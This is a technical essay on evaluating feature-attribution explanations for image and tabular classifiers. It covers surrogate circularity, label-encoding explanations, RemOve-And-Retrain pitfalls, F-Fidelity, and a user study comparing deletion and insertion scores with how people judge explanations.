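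If the evaluator and the surrogate share an error, the test can score a wrong explanation above the correct one. An earlier example had a surrogate that was exact on complete and empty inputs but returned 0.94 for $x_1$ alone and 0.97 for $x_2$ alone, so its Shapley values ranked $x_2$ first. If the evaluator has the same two errors, revealing $x_2$ first gives an insertion curve of 0.5, 0.97 and 1, which beats 0.5, 0.94 and 1 for the correct order. The wrong order also scores better on the deletion test, because hiding $x_2$ first lowers the prediction to 0.94, while hiding $x_1$ first lowers it only to 0.97. Two separately trained networks need not make identical errors, but a shortage of some kind of training record would affect both.

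When the two features are always equal, even a perfect evaluator cannot show which ranking is right. It returns 1 given either feature alone, so both rankings get the same scores, although $f$ uses only $x_1$.

The table also has results that circularity cannot explain. GradCAM doesn't use a surrogate, yet it beats KernelSHAP with a surrogate on exclusion for both datasets and nearly ties with FastSHAP on Imagenette. FastSHAP and KernelSHAP with a surrogate both estimate Shapley values of a surrogate's predictions, but KernelSHAP scores better on inclusion and FastSHAP scores better on exclusion. If the scores measured only how close each method came to those Shapley values, the same method should score better on both.

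The evaluator may also be unreliable over much of each curve. If its training masks hide or keep each of the 196 regions used in the tests by coin flip, nearly every mask leaves about half of them visible, so the evaluator has to extrapolate over almost four-fifths of each curve.

### ViT Shapley under four ways of scoring

Covert, Kim and Lee use the surrogate to make the predictions in their main tests, so they train and score the explainer with the same network.

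On the MURA X-rays, the explainer ViT Shapley had a deletion score of 0.307. The next best method, plain gradients, had 0.537, and a random order had 0.847. ViT Shapley's lead on insertion was much smaller, at 0.971 against 0.957 for RISE.

The methods were also tested on explanations for classes other than the image's true class. ViT Shapley's faithfulness correlation was 0.672 for these classes. Most gradient methods scored about −0.68, because their maps were often similar for every class. The evaluator is unlikely to be the cause of this failure, since a patch that raises the probability of one class must lower the total probability of the others, so one map cannot be right for all of them.

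In the patch-removal experiment mentioned earlier, they measured accuracy on Imagenette with four different models.

| Model that makes the predictions | Training | Result for ViT Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | $f$'s outputs, random masks | Accuracy falls fastest |
| Separate evaluator | True labels, random masks | Accuracy falls fastest |
| Retrained model, as in ROAR | True labels, masks chosen by the explanation | Several other methods do better |
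| Retrained model without positional embeddings | The same, without patch positions | Accuracy falls fastest while few patches are missing |

The separate evaluator reduces the circularity because it never learns from $f$'s outputs. Some circularity remains because a surrogate of an accurate classifier and a network trained on labels approach the same function.

ViT Shapley's lead disappears when the retrained model learns from masks that the explanation chose. Covert, Kim and Lee think this is probably because the deleted patches leak spatial information. Suppose an explanation marks exactly the patches that a fish covers. Hiding them leaves a fish-shaped hole, and a network trained on such images can learn to recognise the outline. Its accuracy then stays high, which counts against the explanation under ROAR, so a method can score worse because it located the object precisely.

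The fourth model tests this idea by omitting positional embeddings, the numbers that mark each patch's place in the grid. A transformer receives its patches as an unordered set, so without these embeddings it has no information about where the removed patches were. ViT Shapley regained its lead on this model, but only for small deletions. This result supports the leakage account but does not prove it, because omitting the embeddings also discards the layout of the visible patches, which is legitimate information.

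### Explanations that encode the answer

A leak raises the score in a test that keeps the selected features instead of deleting them. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports an extreme case with L2X, which trains a selector together with a predictor. When L2X picked a single pixel from each MNIST digit, its predictor identified 96.0% of the digits, compared with 97.8% for a network that received the whole image.

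One pixel of a handwritten digit gives little information about which digit it is. But the selector receives the complete image, so it can identify the digit and select a pixel whose position encodes it. The predictor trains alongside the selector and learns which digit each position represents. Jethani and colleagues prove that it is optimal for such a pair to select at most one feature if the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises larger selections.

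To detect this, they trained an evaluator called EVAL-X on the true labels with coin-flip masks. These masks don't depend on the image, so the positions of the visible pixels contain no code for the evaluator to learn. ROAR instead trains a model on the selector's own masks, and that model can learn the code.

| MNIST accuracy | With the method's own predictor | With EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
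| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The team that developed EVAL-X also developed REAL-X, whose predictor trains on coin-flip masks as EVAL-X does. REAL-X's high EVAL-X score is therefore partly circular, like the surrogate's advantage in the FastSHAP tests. Two other checks avoid this problem.

Two radiologists ranked four explanation methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the regions each method selected were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57. This shows that REAL-X selected medically sensible regions, though the network being explained might have used others.

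The other check used artificial data with 11 features, in which the sign of the eleventh determined which of the others produced the label, so a correct explanation had to include the eleventh. REAL-X always selected it, while the other methods did so in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the method and dataset. But REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features. In one dataset, they made up 10.7% of its choices, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

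The difference barely showed in EVAL-X's results. The researchers scored its predictions by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and REAL-X led the next best method by only 0.005 to 0.021. A mistake that is obvious to anyone who knows the right answer can thus have almost no effect on a removal score.

### What an evaluator on random masks still misses

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition of these codes. An explanation consists of the features it selects and their values. It is encoding if, once the values are known, the fact that the method selected those particular features carries further information about the label. (*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines leakage in a similar way, using a uniformly random selection as the point of comparison.)

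Their main example has three fair coins, $a$, $b$ and $c$. When $c = 1$, the label equals $a$ with probability 0.9, and when $c = 0$, it equals $b$ with probability 0.9. An explanation that shows $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$ is encoding, because the choice depends on $c$, which the explanation never shows.

ROAR gives this explanation a perfect score. Removing $a$ when $c = 1$ leaves $b$ and $c$, which carry no information about the label in that case, so the retrained model can do no better than chance.

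EVAL-X does better but still doesn't catch it. An evaluator that receives only $a$ does not know $c$, so it estimates that the label equals $a$ with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, and predicts $a$. Since the explanation shows $a$ only when $c = 1$, that prediction is right 90% of the time, which is as often as with all three coins visible. EVAL-X can also score the average log-probability of the true label, which takes the evaluator's confidence into account:

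| Features shown | Average log-probability |
|---|---|
| All three | −0.33 |
| $a$ or $b$, depending on $c$ (encoding) | −0.44 |
| Always $a$ | −0.61 |
| Always $c$ | −0.69 |

Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score is never encoding. The proof assumes no limit on the number of features an explanation can include. If the limit is one feature, the encoding explanation scores best, as in the table.

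Exact Shapley values have the same problem when an analyst keeps only the top feature. For the input $a = 1$, $b = 0$, $c = 1$, the probability of label 1 is 0.9, and the conditional Shapley values are 0.3 for $a$, −0.1 for $b$ and 0.2 for $c$, so $c$ gets credit in the full list. But if the scores explain the more likely label, the top feature is always $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$, which is the encoding explanation. Every insertion test starts by showing only this top feature.

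Puli and colleagues separate the two kinds of explanation by measuring how much the selection reveals about the label beyond what the selected values reveal. Their test, STRIPE-X, uses this measure to rank every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. With it, they found encoding in explanations that language models wrote for the sentiment of film reviews. A method that always selects the same useless feature is non-encoding, so STRIPE-X must rank it above the explanation that shows $a$ or $b$. A good STRIPE-X score rules out encoding, but it does not show that the explanation found the features $f$ uses.

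The true label can also get into an explanation through the researcher's choice of which class to explain. *Don't be fooled* (2023) shows that a method with access to the true label can give low scores to features that are evidence against it. A model can then score better when it sees only the top-ranked features than when it sees all of them. ViT Shapley's main insertion tests used explanations of each image's true class, so this effect could influence their results. The FastSHAP tests used explanations of the class that $f$ predicted.

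### Blurred maps and partial deletions

The shape of a mask affects the score even when the mask is random and contains no information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two kinds of random deletion on photographs of birds. A retrained network was 71% accurate when they removed half of each image as scattered pixels, but only 28% accurate when they removed half as a single rectangle. Removing scattered pixels loses little information because neighbouring pixels are similar.

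They then blurred the maps produced by several explanation methods, without using the model or the image. Blurring can't add information about the model, but it makes masks more compact. It improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another simple filter improved it in 74. A revised version of the test, ROAD, had the same bias.

Jethani and colleagues describe KernelSHAP's image maps as noisy and those of FastSHAP, which uses an explainer network, as reliably highlighting the important objects. FastSHAP's better exclusion scores may therefore come partly from its more compact masks. Those tests use a different evaluator from ROAR's, but removing a compact region takes away more information than removing scattered pixels, whichever model makes the predictions.

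Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, tried to fix both the unfamiliar inputs and the leak. They fine-tune the original classifier on its labels while randomly removing up to a fixed share $\beta$ of each input, so one fine-tuned model works for all explanations. The test then removes a random part of the features that an explanation marks as important, but never more than a share $\beta$ of the input. With 196 patches and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 19 patches, so a test that would normally remove 50 of 100 marked patches removes only 19.

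Randomly choosing which marked patches to remove blurs the outline of the marked region, though 19 gaps within 100 marked patches are still more clustered than 19 gaps anywhere in the image. Limiting the number of removed patches also has a drawback. Vision transformers cope well with a few missing patches, so small deletions may not change the prediction enough to distinguish two good explanations.

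Zheng and colleagues also checked whether F-Fidelity ranks explanations correctly. They degraded an existing explanation method step by step with random noise, so they knew in advance how the versions should rank. Across images, time series and text, F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier tests did. Without fine-tuning, the standard removal score was sometimes better for completely random explanations than for ones that matched the known answer.

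The check shows that a score falls as noise increases, which is a fair minimum requirement. It doesn't show that the score is a valid way to compare a surrogate-based explanation with one based on marginal removal, because the two explanations differ in what they measure, not in how much noise they contain.

### Scores and the people who use explanations

A test score might still be useful if it predicted which explanations help people. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tested this with 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, who made 3,735 decisions about cases from financial, medical and census data. Each case came with either no explanation or one of eight kinds of Shapley value, in a random order that the participants did not know. The same explainer design produced all eight kinds, so differences between them came from their definitions and not the software.

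| | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) | Odds of being rated clear | Odds of higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Marginal, features drawn separately | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Conditional on the model's output | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

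The clarity column compares each kind of explanation with the average explanation, and the confidence column compares it with no explanation. A value of 1 means no difference. The zero baseline scored best on deletion but was the least clear of the eight. The kind that fills the gaps from records that received a particular output scored best on insertion but was also among the most confusing. After controlling for the difficulty of the case and the analyst's experience, the researchers found that neither the deletion score nor the insertion score predicted clarity or confidence.

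No kind of explanation reliably made people's decisions more accurate, but several made people more confident, conditional values most of all. Showing surrogate-based scores to analysts could therefore raise their confidence without improving their decisions.

The audit estimated conditional values by giving more weight to similar records, not by training a surrogate. Its explainer reproduced these values less well than most other kinds, finding the true top feature 63% of the time, compared with 80% for marginal values. The audit also covered only tabular data. A correct explanation can confuse people or leave their decisions unchanged, so usefulness is not the same as correctness. The results undermine the use of deletion and insertion scores as a stand-in for human benefit, but the researchers still recommend the scores for debugging.

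### Planting the answer

A test that avoids the circularity needs correct scores that don't come from a network trained on masked inputs. The experiments with 16 and 11 artificial features have such answers, as do the simulations that compare surrogates with a known conditional expectation, but all of them use far fewer features than an image has.

An experimenter could create a test with a known correct explanation by pasting a red or blue square into the same patch of every photograph in a set of real photographs, choosing the colour by coin flip, and training a classifier to name the colour. Nothing else in the photograph is related to the label, so a classifier that is always right and fully confident must take its answer from the square. For a red image, the conditional expectation of the probability of "red" is 1 for every subset of patches that includes the square and 0.5 for every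 subset that does not. The Shapley value is therefore 0.5 for that patch and 0 for each of the other 195.

This gives the correct value for any subset of 196 patches without a second network. The experimenter could measure the surrogate's error directly and check whether insertion and deletion tests rank more accurate explanations higher. The test should include explanations that are wrong in known ways, such as a random order, a blurred map and a map that encodes the colour in the position of an irrelevant patch.

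One square is an easy case, because a surrogate for an ordinary classifier has to average over evidence spread across the whole image. Adding a second square that matches the first in 90% of the images makes the test harder and reproduces the two-feature example. If the label follows the first square, then in an image where the two match, the conditional scores are 0.3 for the first square and 0.2 for the second. The marginal scores are 0.5 and 0, provided the classifier treats spliced photographs like real ones. The experimenter would then have to decide which pair of scores is correct before evaluating any method.
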